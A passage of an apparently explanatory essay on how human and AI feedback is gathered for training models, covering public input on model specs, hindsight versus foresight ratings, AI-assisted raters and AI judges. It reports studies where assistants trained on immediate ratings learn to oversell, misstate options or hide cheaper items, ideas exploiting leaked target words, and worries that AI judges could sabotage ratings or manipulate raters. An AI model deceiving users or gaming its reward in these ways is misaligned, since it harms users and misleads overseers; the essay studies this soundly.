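The researchers suspected that published cases make the task too easy. The writers of such cases leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that show what is at stake, and the models may also have seen the cases in training. So the researchers prepared 12 new cases that included irrelevant details and avoided loaded words. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the untrained people at spotting the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. Its Bradley–Terry score was 0.35 below the untrained people's, so raters would prefer its answer to theirs about 41% of the time. Today's models might do better, but the result is a reason to distrust good scores on tidy cases, which most tests use. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match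 human judgments on carefully curated scenarios.

Kilov and colleagues also collected professional philosophers' answers to the new cases, and the raters did not find them better than the untrained people's answers on any of the five skills. The researchers think this suggests that the untrained people reasoned about as well as the philosophers. They had used only the best of several answers to each case, which would have helped the untrained group if its answers varied more. But the raters were also untrained. If philosophers notice things that most people miss, most people may not recognize this as an improvement, just as general readers did not share trained readers' view of which model wrote best. These raters might also fail to recognize when a model surpassed the philosophers, or overrate one that only sounded wise.

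People seem to distinguish between applying moral rules and making moral decisions. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants' average preference for an AI was 46.9 for checking compliance with moral rules and 34.5 for making the moral decision. Many liked that an AI has no selfish motives but thought moral decisions need a person. This is close to Coyne's distinction between extending someone else's judgment and having authority.

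### Asking the public about written principles

Companies increasingly write documents describing how their models should behave and have models apply these documents to individual cases. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, considers them the part of alignment where changes have the most effect, and warns that US laws about their contents would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. For now, companies mostly write the documents themselves. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, describes helping write Claude's constitution as an Anthropic employee.

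Written principles give the public something more manageable to decide than thousands of separate ratings. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared one such document, the company's Model Spec, with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 requests on which people's values differ, and explained their rankings. A model then ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

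The 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems, because the document is vague in places and the model that applied it had already learned from data about human preferences. Where the wording was ambiguous, the model may have chosen what people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the document.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with an automated method and partly by having a researcher read the responses. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the model to recognize an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging one conversation, such as a permissive rule allowing large-scale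 political manipulation.

In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion but had no authority, because OpenAI made every decision. The company acknowledges this and other limits. Participants had to read English, they did not weigh one principle against another, and nobody asked them whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the same exercise, shows how to learn more from each person. Participants also scored criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. When a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted the answer to cite real trials and discuss whether the payments would discourage work. They did not want it to hint that poorer people are lazy. A well-informed model could help to meet the first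 two criteria, which concern the evidence an answer should cover, but the third is mainly about respect.

The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, and the criteria matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. The answers were hard to tell apart because all were versions of one that participants had already liked.

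But summarizing the criteria can hide conflicts between them. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral commentary unless the user asked for it, while others were to discuss the effects on gender equality and the drawbacks for women. The shortened list, which keeps at most four compatible criteria, includes gender equality and drops the criterion against moral commentary. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shortened list often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they also published the full list.

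OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in exercises like this one. A representative sample would make future rounds a better reflection of public opinion, but it wouldn't ensure that participants had settled or well-informed views. Participants need time, reliable briefings and a chance to hear from people who disagree to form such views. A developer could ask them the same questions before the discussion, straight afterwards and some months later. If their answers changed during the discussion and then stayed the same, they probably formed a view they didn't have before.

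Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. This would meet Coyne's condition of a representative group, though companies would still have to agree to follow its decisions. Its members would also need someone to tell them what AI systems can do and what effects each rule would have. If they got that information from a chatbot, they would be in the same position as Ana.

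## Should raters judge how an answer looks or how it turned out?

Ana could not check the overdose figures when she decided what the chatbot should say. A year later, researchers could count the overdoses, and no chatbot could change the count by describing it well. Similarly, someone who asks which television to buy can rate the answer when they read it or after watching the television for a week.

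The first rating is foresight feedback, because it includes a forecast of how things will go. The second is hindsight feedback, which a person gives after seeing what came of acting on the answer. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is usually foresight feedback. Hindsight feedback takes less skill to give, since seeing that a program crashed is easier than predicting the crash from the code.

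### How an answer influences its own rating

A forecast is a weak basis for a rating when the model supplied most of the information behind it. Liang, Hu and colleagues put this formally in Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, whose argument fits in two lines. Let a be what the user does after the conversation, s a possible state of the world, and U(s, a) how well the action works out for the user in that state. Then

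foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s, a)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after talking to the model, and w(s) is the probability of s according to a source that never saw the conversation. The model can influence the action a in both lines, which is the purpose of advice. But it can influence b only in the first, by making the user too optimistic.

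Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A dishonest assistant recommends one anyway and leaves the customer 95% sure that it has 8K, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An honest assistant says that none has 8K, and the customer leaves, so the value is 0. Training on foresight feedback therefore favors the lie. If the outside source gives the recommended television only a 10% chance of having 8K, its hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and training on hindsight feedback favors the honest answer.

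### Training a shopping assistant on simulated results

Waiting for real customers to regret real purchases would be slow, and in other settings unethical. Liang and colleagues simulated both the customers and the results with a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. Their procedure works like this:

1. A program invents a shop with three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features, and gives the customer a requirement such as 8K. The assistant can see the features, but the customer has to ask.
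2. The simulated customer talks to the assistants of two shops, and in each shop buys one of the three items or nothing.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase met the requirement. (The researchers call this partial hindsight. In another version, the customer learns everything about the items.)
4. The simulated customer picks the shop with the better service.
5. After 10,000 such comparisons, the researchers train the assistant to give the kind of answers that won.

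Ordinary RLHF skips step 3. To measure the real value of simulated customers' purchases, the researchers scored a purchase that missed the requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. When they trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, without step 3, the customers' satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value of their purchases fell to −0.71. With step 3, the value rose to 0.18.

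They then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person consulted one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Value of the decision | Regret |
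|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were too close to tell the two assistants apart, although one of them led most of its buyers into a purchase they wanted to undo. Immediate ratings correlated with the value of the decision for the assistant trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant. Immediate ratings can therefore be informative about an honest model and stop being informative when the model learns to oversell, and this change can't be detected from the ratings alone.

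These people spent about five minutes judging an invented purchase with an invented requirement. They had no money at stake and would not have to live with the television. The training feedback also came from a model, and the evidence that it resembled human feedback is thin. Llama's choice of shop matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but that result is compatible with a true match rate of about 75%.

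A shop is also an easy case, because the product table shows whether a television has 8K. A developer with that table could have checked the assistant's claims directly and might not have needed hindsight. The method would be more valuable where no such table exists, but the simulation would then have less information to work with. Encouragingly, the hindsight version, which had trained only on shopping, also did better on a general test of made-up claims. It scored 0.50 (higher is better), against 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback.

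### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

The best evidence on judging answers by how they turned out comes from studies of research ideas. In one study, experts rated a model's ideas for research on language models above those of human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ideas were as good as they looked by having 43 researchers carry them out.

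Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea from a human expert (19 projects) or from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 projects), without knowing which. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

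| Score from 1 to 10 | Expert ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the expert ideas' scores on all four measures. Most of the project reviewers had not reviewed the ideas, but harsher reviewing alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The expert ideas went through the same change of reviewers, and their scores held on everything except the overall measure, where they fell about a third as much as the AI ideas' scores.

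The study shows that the AI ideas lost a clear lead over the expert ideas once people tried them. They ended up scoring lower, but this doesn't establish that they were worse. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the expert ideas are significantly ahead on most measures. But reviews of the same project all respond to the same results, so they aren't separate evidence. With one average score per project, none of the differences is significant.

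The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. One called the prospects of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict". After the experiments, they could see that a method did "not show marked improvements" over a simple alternative, that it cost too much to run, or that the experiments lacked an obvious comparison. Six of the AI ideas also included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

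The AI ideas' full-point drop in novelty is odd, because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. Perhaps the finished papers made it easier to see how much the ideas resembled earlier work. Or a disappointing result may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else. If so, knowing the result biases judgments too, and a developer should ask for judgments that don't depend on the result before revealing it.

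Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, so reviewers could not reliably tell in advance which ideas would do well. Reviewers also disagree more about ideas than about finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compares 56% agreement among experts who ranked ideas with 66% and 72% among reviewers of complete papers at two conferences.

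AI judges have the same difficulty. Li and Chen gave an AI judge 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained a version that its authors later carried out and a quick AI rewrite that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the rewrite in 10 pairs and the authors' version in 13, and its choice in the other three depended on the order of presentation. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had only the text, which did not show which idea had held up in an experiment.

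### What stronger models changed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and that study covered only ideas for prompting a model. The closest tests of later models score ideas by experimental results instead of reviewers' ratings. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight problems in AI research, and a separate coding model ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score on each problem with less than half the computing time (an estimated factor of 2.3, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37). AI ideas therefore don't always lose their lead over human ideas when they are tested.

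But these models saw the result of each experiment before they designed the next. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from two models, and the models' efficiency fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that much of the models' success came from hindsight rather than better first guesses. Progress may also differ between fields. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI papers trailed human ones on execution and, by a much wider margin, on the quality of the idea.

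Developers can also use experimental results directly as a reward. Si, Yang and colleagues built a system that automatically ran hundreds of AI-generated ideas (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026). By proposing improvements based on earlier results, a model found a training method that raised a small model's math accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student in a Stanford course. But reinforcement learning on the same kind of results improved only the average idea, not the best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to run.

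During development, ideas also repeatedly let a model see the words it was supposed to predict, until the researchers closed the loophole. Seeing those words would have produced excellent results without real progress, much as the robot claw only seemed to grasp its object. A measured result can be as easy to exploit as a rater's approval if the measurement leaves something out.

### Late results and lucky ones

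Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough into the future will make nearly the same choices as one who sees everything. Suppose each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. After N steps, what the rater hasn't yet seen can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, 50 steps of hindsight lower this limit from 9 to about 0.05. If γ is 0.99, they lower it only from 99 to about 60. Hindsight soon becomes reliable for a choice whose effects fade quickly, such as where to eat tonight, but takes longer for one whose effects last, such as what to study.

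Financial advice is an extreme case because its results can take decades to appear. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote prompts asking AI models how to spend and invest. To judge the advice, the researchers simulated people who followed it from age 22 to 89. Real customers could not have provided those ratings in time to improve the models.

Even a result that arrives quickly may be weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so if good and bad advice were equally common, one success would raise the chance that the advice was good from 50% to only 58%. An approval from the better raters in the first section's table had a ratio of 4.5, and it would take five successes in a row to provide stronger evidence than that. When luck matters this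 much, a competent person who reads the advice can judge it better than someone who only sees how it turned out.

Repeating an experiment helps when it is easy to do. The best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. A person who asks whether to leave a job can't make the same choice several times to see how much the outcome varies.

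### Did the advice make the difference?

A user who feels better after following a chatbot's advice may credit the chatbot, but might have felt better anyway. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice brought no lasting benefit compared with a casual conversation. No single user could have reported this, because it depends on a comparison with people who got no advice.

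The advice may not even have affected the decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. Donors' later regret or satisfaction with their choice would therefore not have been evidence about the AI's advice.

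The timing of the question matters too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users put them in a better mood than a chatbot that avoided one. The benefit shrank from session to session, and users' psychological and social health did not improve. A developer who asked users after the first session would have favored a chatbot with no lasting advantage.

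*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the sycophancy study described earlier, measured such delayed effects in a three-week experiment. It randomly assigned 1,400 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations. Comparing the sycophantic and neutral groups isolates the effect of flattery, while the group without a chatbot helps to measure the effect of talking to one at all. This design can show which kind of chatbot is better for people, but researchers can't use it to rate each of a million answers.

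### Harms that nobody reports

Some people don't recognize a bad outcome even after living through it. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which users of Claude acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, and some ended relationships or lost money. Most of the users still held the belief afterwards, so their feedback in hindsight would have been as favorable as their first reaction.

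A result can also look fine because the user never sees the alternative. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two were suitable, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it and saw no reason to complain, since it did have adjustable racks. On the researchers' measure, though, the purchase scored 770/950 = 0.81 rather than 1. Showing customers all the items afterwards would have exposed the omission, but showing every alternative is much harder when someone is choosing a surgeon than in a simulated shop.

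Other results are too dangerous to wait for. A developer can't test a doubtful drug dose by giving it to people and seeing who falls ill. Even when each use seems safe, rare harms can take many uses to appear. If an answer seriously injures one in 10,000 people who follow it, about 30,000 people would have to follow it for there to be a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. Someone has to judge such answers in advance, even though that judgment may be wrong.

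### When the simulated future is wrong

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait and the danger of observing real ones, but the simulator can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes do less damage than a user's because the assistant cannot induce them. When they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, the purchases were still worth 0.12 on average, not far below the 0.18 with the large one.

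This is an advantage, but the assistant can still learn to exploit mistakes it didn't cause. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement cures headaches, recommending it will always seem to turn out well, and training will make the assistant recommend it more often. Still, the assistant can oversell only what the simulator already overrates, rather than anything at all, as it can with foresight feedback.

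How much that matters depends on how well models predict. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only half of the variation in the results, and it underestimated the large effects. The researchers estimate that picking the idea it ranked highest would yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea. Such predictions are good enough to decide which experiments to run first, but not to replace the experiments.

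Models do worse on broader questions. According to *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism behind a future advance from a list of options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen, it was right 49% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. A simulator like this could write a believable account of how a research plan succeeded even if it couldn't predict whether the plan would succeed. A rater who read that account would again be judging plausibility.

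### Which tasks allow hindsight feedback

Hindsight feedback works best when the result arrives soon, the user can see it, and the answer was its main cause.

| Task | When the result arrives | What hindsight feedback can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | Minutes to days | Whether it runs, though not whether it has a hidden security flaw |
| Recommending a product | Days to weeks | Whether it met the need, though not whether a better one existed |
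| Proposing a machine learning experiment | Hours to days | Whether the idea worked, if someone repeats the run |
| Giving personal advice | Weeks to years | Whether a group of users did better than a comparison group |
| Planning for retirement | Decades | Nothing in time to help, except by simulation |
| Advising on a risky drug dose | After someone is hurt | Nothing that a developer could deliberately collect |
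| Writing a story | When the reader finishes it | The reader's enjoyment, which an ordinary rating also reports |

For questions of value, results can correct the facts, such as Ana's overdose figures, but not the weights.

When results are available, a developer doesn't need to collect them for every answer. In Liang and colleagues' study, one assistant's average rating fell by 1.09 points once people learned the outcome, while the other's hardly changed. A developer could therefore find out whether a model oversells, even if its immediate ratings are excellent, by asking a random sample of users to rate it after the conversation and again after the result. The developer would have to follow up with people who had stopped using the product, because those with the worst results may be the least likely to come back and rate it.

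## How should the work of judging be divided between people and AI?

Developers often need an answer judged long before its outcome is known, and the rater may be less skilled than the model that wrote it. AI can help in two ways. In rater assistance, a person judges the answer using an AI tool that finds evidence, points out possible flaws or does part of the checking. In hybridization, people and AI judge separately, and the developer uses whichever judgment is more likely to be right on each question.

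AI can help people judge in several ways. In a critique, a model lists what may be wrong with an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Decomposition splits a hard question into smaller ones that a person can check. All of them rely on the hope that someone who could not have found a mistake will recognize it when it is pointed out.

### Why people might still be needed

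Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for combining both approaches, because people and AI have different strengths. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define human–AI complementarity as the conditions under which a team of people and AI outperforms either alone. This can happen even when people are worse judges overall, as long as they are better on some questions and the developer knows which ones.

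The group's paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, gives reasons to keep people involved even if AI becomes the better judge on average. AI skills are uneven, so a model may do unexpectedly badly on some problems. An answer that exploits a weakness in an AI judge may not also fool a person. A capable AI judge might also sabotage the ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience guarding against sabotage by people. And on questions about human preferences, the researchers consider people more accurate than AI by definition.

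A commenter on the group's forum post objected to this last claim. The commenter argued that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes contradict themselves, and that AI will eventually predict human behavior well even in new situations. A developer could then use the predictions instead of asking people.

The group replied that it meant something is a human value only if people hold it, so people have to confirm that a model has understood their values, preferably after time to reflect and discuss. It was not claiming that every rating is accurate. The commenter answered that a committee doesn't need to meet if a model can predict its decision, and that meeting gives the model a chance to manipulate the committee.

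An accurate prediction of a person's rating gives a developer as much information as the rating itself. But the developer can only check whether predictions are accurate by asking people, and success on familiar questions is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. A prediction also lacks the authority of a person's actual decision, just as a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. Predictions can therefore reduce how often developers need to ask people, but can't replace asking them altogether.

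### When raters defer to the AI

AI assistance looked promising in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and others were about long passages that people had limited time to read. People with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

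*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this result. On the MMLU questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

If a person answers the questions they know and uses the assistant's answers for the rest, the two can score higher together than either would alone, even if the person never catches an AI mistake. Suppose the person knows 30 of 100 answers and would get about 48 right alone by guessing the rest from four options. The assistant gets 65% right, both overall and on the 70 questions the person doesn't know. Together they get 30 + 0.65 × 70, or about 76, right. But once the assistant also gets the person's 30 questions right,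 the person no longer improves the score.

Recchia and colleagues then tested 192 people on questions they were unlikely to know, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the assistant was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Talking to it raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer.

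Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the assistant was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second study, people researched an AI model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

These results fit a review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when it was better. Raters are in the second situation when the model they judge is more skilled than they are.

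### Help that a rater can check

Assistance worked better in a study of court cases, where people could check the AI's evidence themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examines debt cases in which a court can rule for the debt collector because the debtor hasn't responded. Someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, such as the deadline for suing. Case files averaged about 55 pages. The researchers built an AI tool that recommended a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the relevant quotes and tables in the original documents.

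In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, the tool reduced errors by up to 62%. The students could interpret a payment date once they saw it, and mostly needed help finding it. Highlighting a step in an advanced proof may not help a rater in the same way, since the rater may still not know whether the step is valid.

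Results for critiques are less clear. Leike describes an OpenAI project that trained models to point out bugs in code. The models got better at finding bugs that people had planted, but the researchers could not establish that the critiques helped people judge the code more accurately.

Another experiment that Leike describes changed how a model wrote its answers instead. One model was trained to write correct solutions to school math problems that a small checking model would accept, and another was trained to write wrong solutions that it would accept. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the model that wrote easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it could have.

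The DeepMind researchers tested which parts of an AI tool's output help raters judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers are factually accurate. The tool searched the web, quoted relevant pages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The researchers focused on 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw only the search results and quotes were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as raters without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, seeing the verdict brought them no significant benefit.

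Showing raters two opposing arguments had little effect either way, perhaps because they ignored the long text. Debate had a larger effect in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. Among participants with mainstream views, a single AI adviser turned 22.9% of all judgments from right to wrong, while a debate turned 8.6%. About 64% of judgments in both groups were right beforehand, so the adviser overturned more than a third of the correct ones and the debate about an eighth. Researchers often use weaker models in place of human judges in such experiments. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two respond differently.

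AI assistance that helps raters at first can also stop helping them. By a later round of the DeepMind study, practice had raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences the AI was unsure about, showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers therefore need to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

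### Sending each question to the better judge

Hybridization needs a way to predict who will be right. The DeepMind team ran its AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. If more than 62% agreed, the team kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise it used the majority verdict of human raters. The gain in accuracy is

gain = share of questions sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

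The team sent 280 of 1,918 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Because these were 14.6% of the sentences, the 10.8-point improvement on them raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The human majority alone reached only 80.6%.

When raters also saw the search results and quotes, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

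The method also leaves many mistakes uncorrected. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. It was confident about roughly 125 of those, which no person reviewed.

A wider test found almost no gain from combining human and AI judgments. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone, a difference that could easily be luck.

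On 8.9% of questions, the model was wrong and people were right, so always choosing correctly between them would have given about 78% accuracy. But the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at indicating which verdicts to distrust.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions where the model was least confident. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right and only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. Decomposition, in which the model breaks a question into smaller ones, helped with questions about long passages but failed at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about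 gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Dividing the work by kind of question may be better than dividing it by confidence. In one set of deception tasks, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. A developer could send questions about manipulation to people and questions about technical threats to AI. Specialists might add more than these participants, who had no particular expertise.

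### Testing whether an AI judge can replace raters

If people seldom improve on an AI judge, a developer may want to stop hiring them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide. It asks whether the AI judge is at least as good a substitute for the group as one of the group's own members. In outline, it works like this:

1. At least three people and the AI judge rate the same 50 to 100 items.
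2. The developer sets one person aside and measures how closely that person's ratings match those of the others, then does the same for the AI.
3. A statistical test checks whether the AI matches the others at least as well, with some allowance for its lower cost.
4. The developer repeats this for each person. The AI passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

This test is fairer than demanding perfect agreement, which people don't reach either. In the researchers' experiments, at least one AI judge passed on nine of ten datasets, but they tried six models and four ways of prompting them. A developer who tries many combinations should test the winner again on new items, because it may have passed by luck.

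The test treats the other raters as the standard, so it is unreliable when they share a mistake. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the ordinary raters approved the 50 polished ones and were right about only half of all the answers. An AI judge that also approves whatever is polished would match them perfectly and pass, while one that gets every answer right would match them on only 50 answers and fail.

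The test can also be too easy. If raters choose almost at random, the person set aside agrees with the others little more often than chance, so an AI judge that chooses at random does about as well. The judge could then qualify as a replacement for those raters even though neither its judgments nor theirs are worth paying for.

Calderon and colleagues offer versions of their test that compare the AI with a single expert or give better raters more weight. These help as long as someone knows who the better raters are. The DeepMind researchers expect reliable reference answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. In matters of taste, the raters' reactions are the standard, so the test still makes sense if the raters represent the intended readers.

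### When an AI judge has the writer's weaknesses

An AI judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it judges. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose in 10% of its answers. A judge that misses a fifth of these errors would leave an undetected wrong dose in 2% of all answers. If the judge learned the same false fact as the model and misses four fifths, that would rise to 8%. Asking the judge again, or another copy of it, would hardly help.

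This problem arises in practice. In the study of user complaints, an AI judge was worse at recognizing a correction when it could not fix the error by itself. A judge from another company may do better, but not if both models learned the same misconception from the same websites.

AI judges can also favor their own writing. Epoch AI's staff graded models' work by hand and found that the models had rated their own output above better human work. Such a preference would distort comparisons between models or between a model and a person. It matters less when a developer compares two answers from the same model, because a constant bonus for that model's writing applies to both answers and cancels out. A mistake that the writer and the judge share doesn't cancel out, and training can reward it.

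To measure the preference, a developer can have the judge compare pairs of answers whose relative quality is already known. The judge is biased if it chooses the worse answer more often when it wrote that answer itself. But this test again requires reliable verdicts from another source.

### When raters secretly use AI

Ratings collected from people may already contain AI verdicts. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports for 404 Media that contractors were fired for using AI while working on OpenAI's models. One contractor saw people use it "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

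Internal documents prohibit the people who review contractors' work from using AI. Reviewers also can't use AI detection software, which the documents call unreliable, and must instead look for an overall pattern of warning signs, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and finishing very quickly. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said it prohibits AI use and removes people when it confirms a case. Cox's report doesn't establish how common AI use is among contractors, because nobody can count those who were never caught.

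A verdict copied from an AI may be more accurate than the rater's own if the AI is better at checking code. But the developer will mistake the copy for a person's independent check of the AI's judgment. If all three people in Calderon and colleagues' test copied the same AI judge, that judge would pass automatically. Copying also raises agreement between raters, so a company that removes people who disagree with the majority might remove the honest ones.

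When a developer asks raters for their personal reactions, their answers add no information if they copy them from a chatbot. A chatbot can at best predict whether a rater enjoyed a story, and the developer could have asked it for that prediction without paying the rater.

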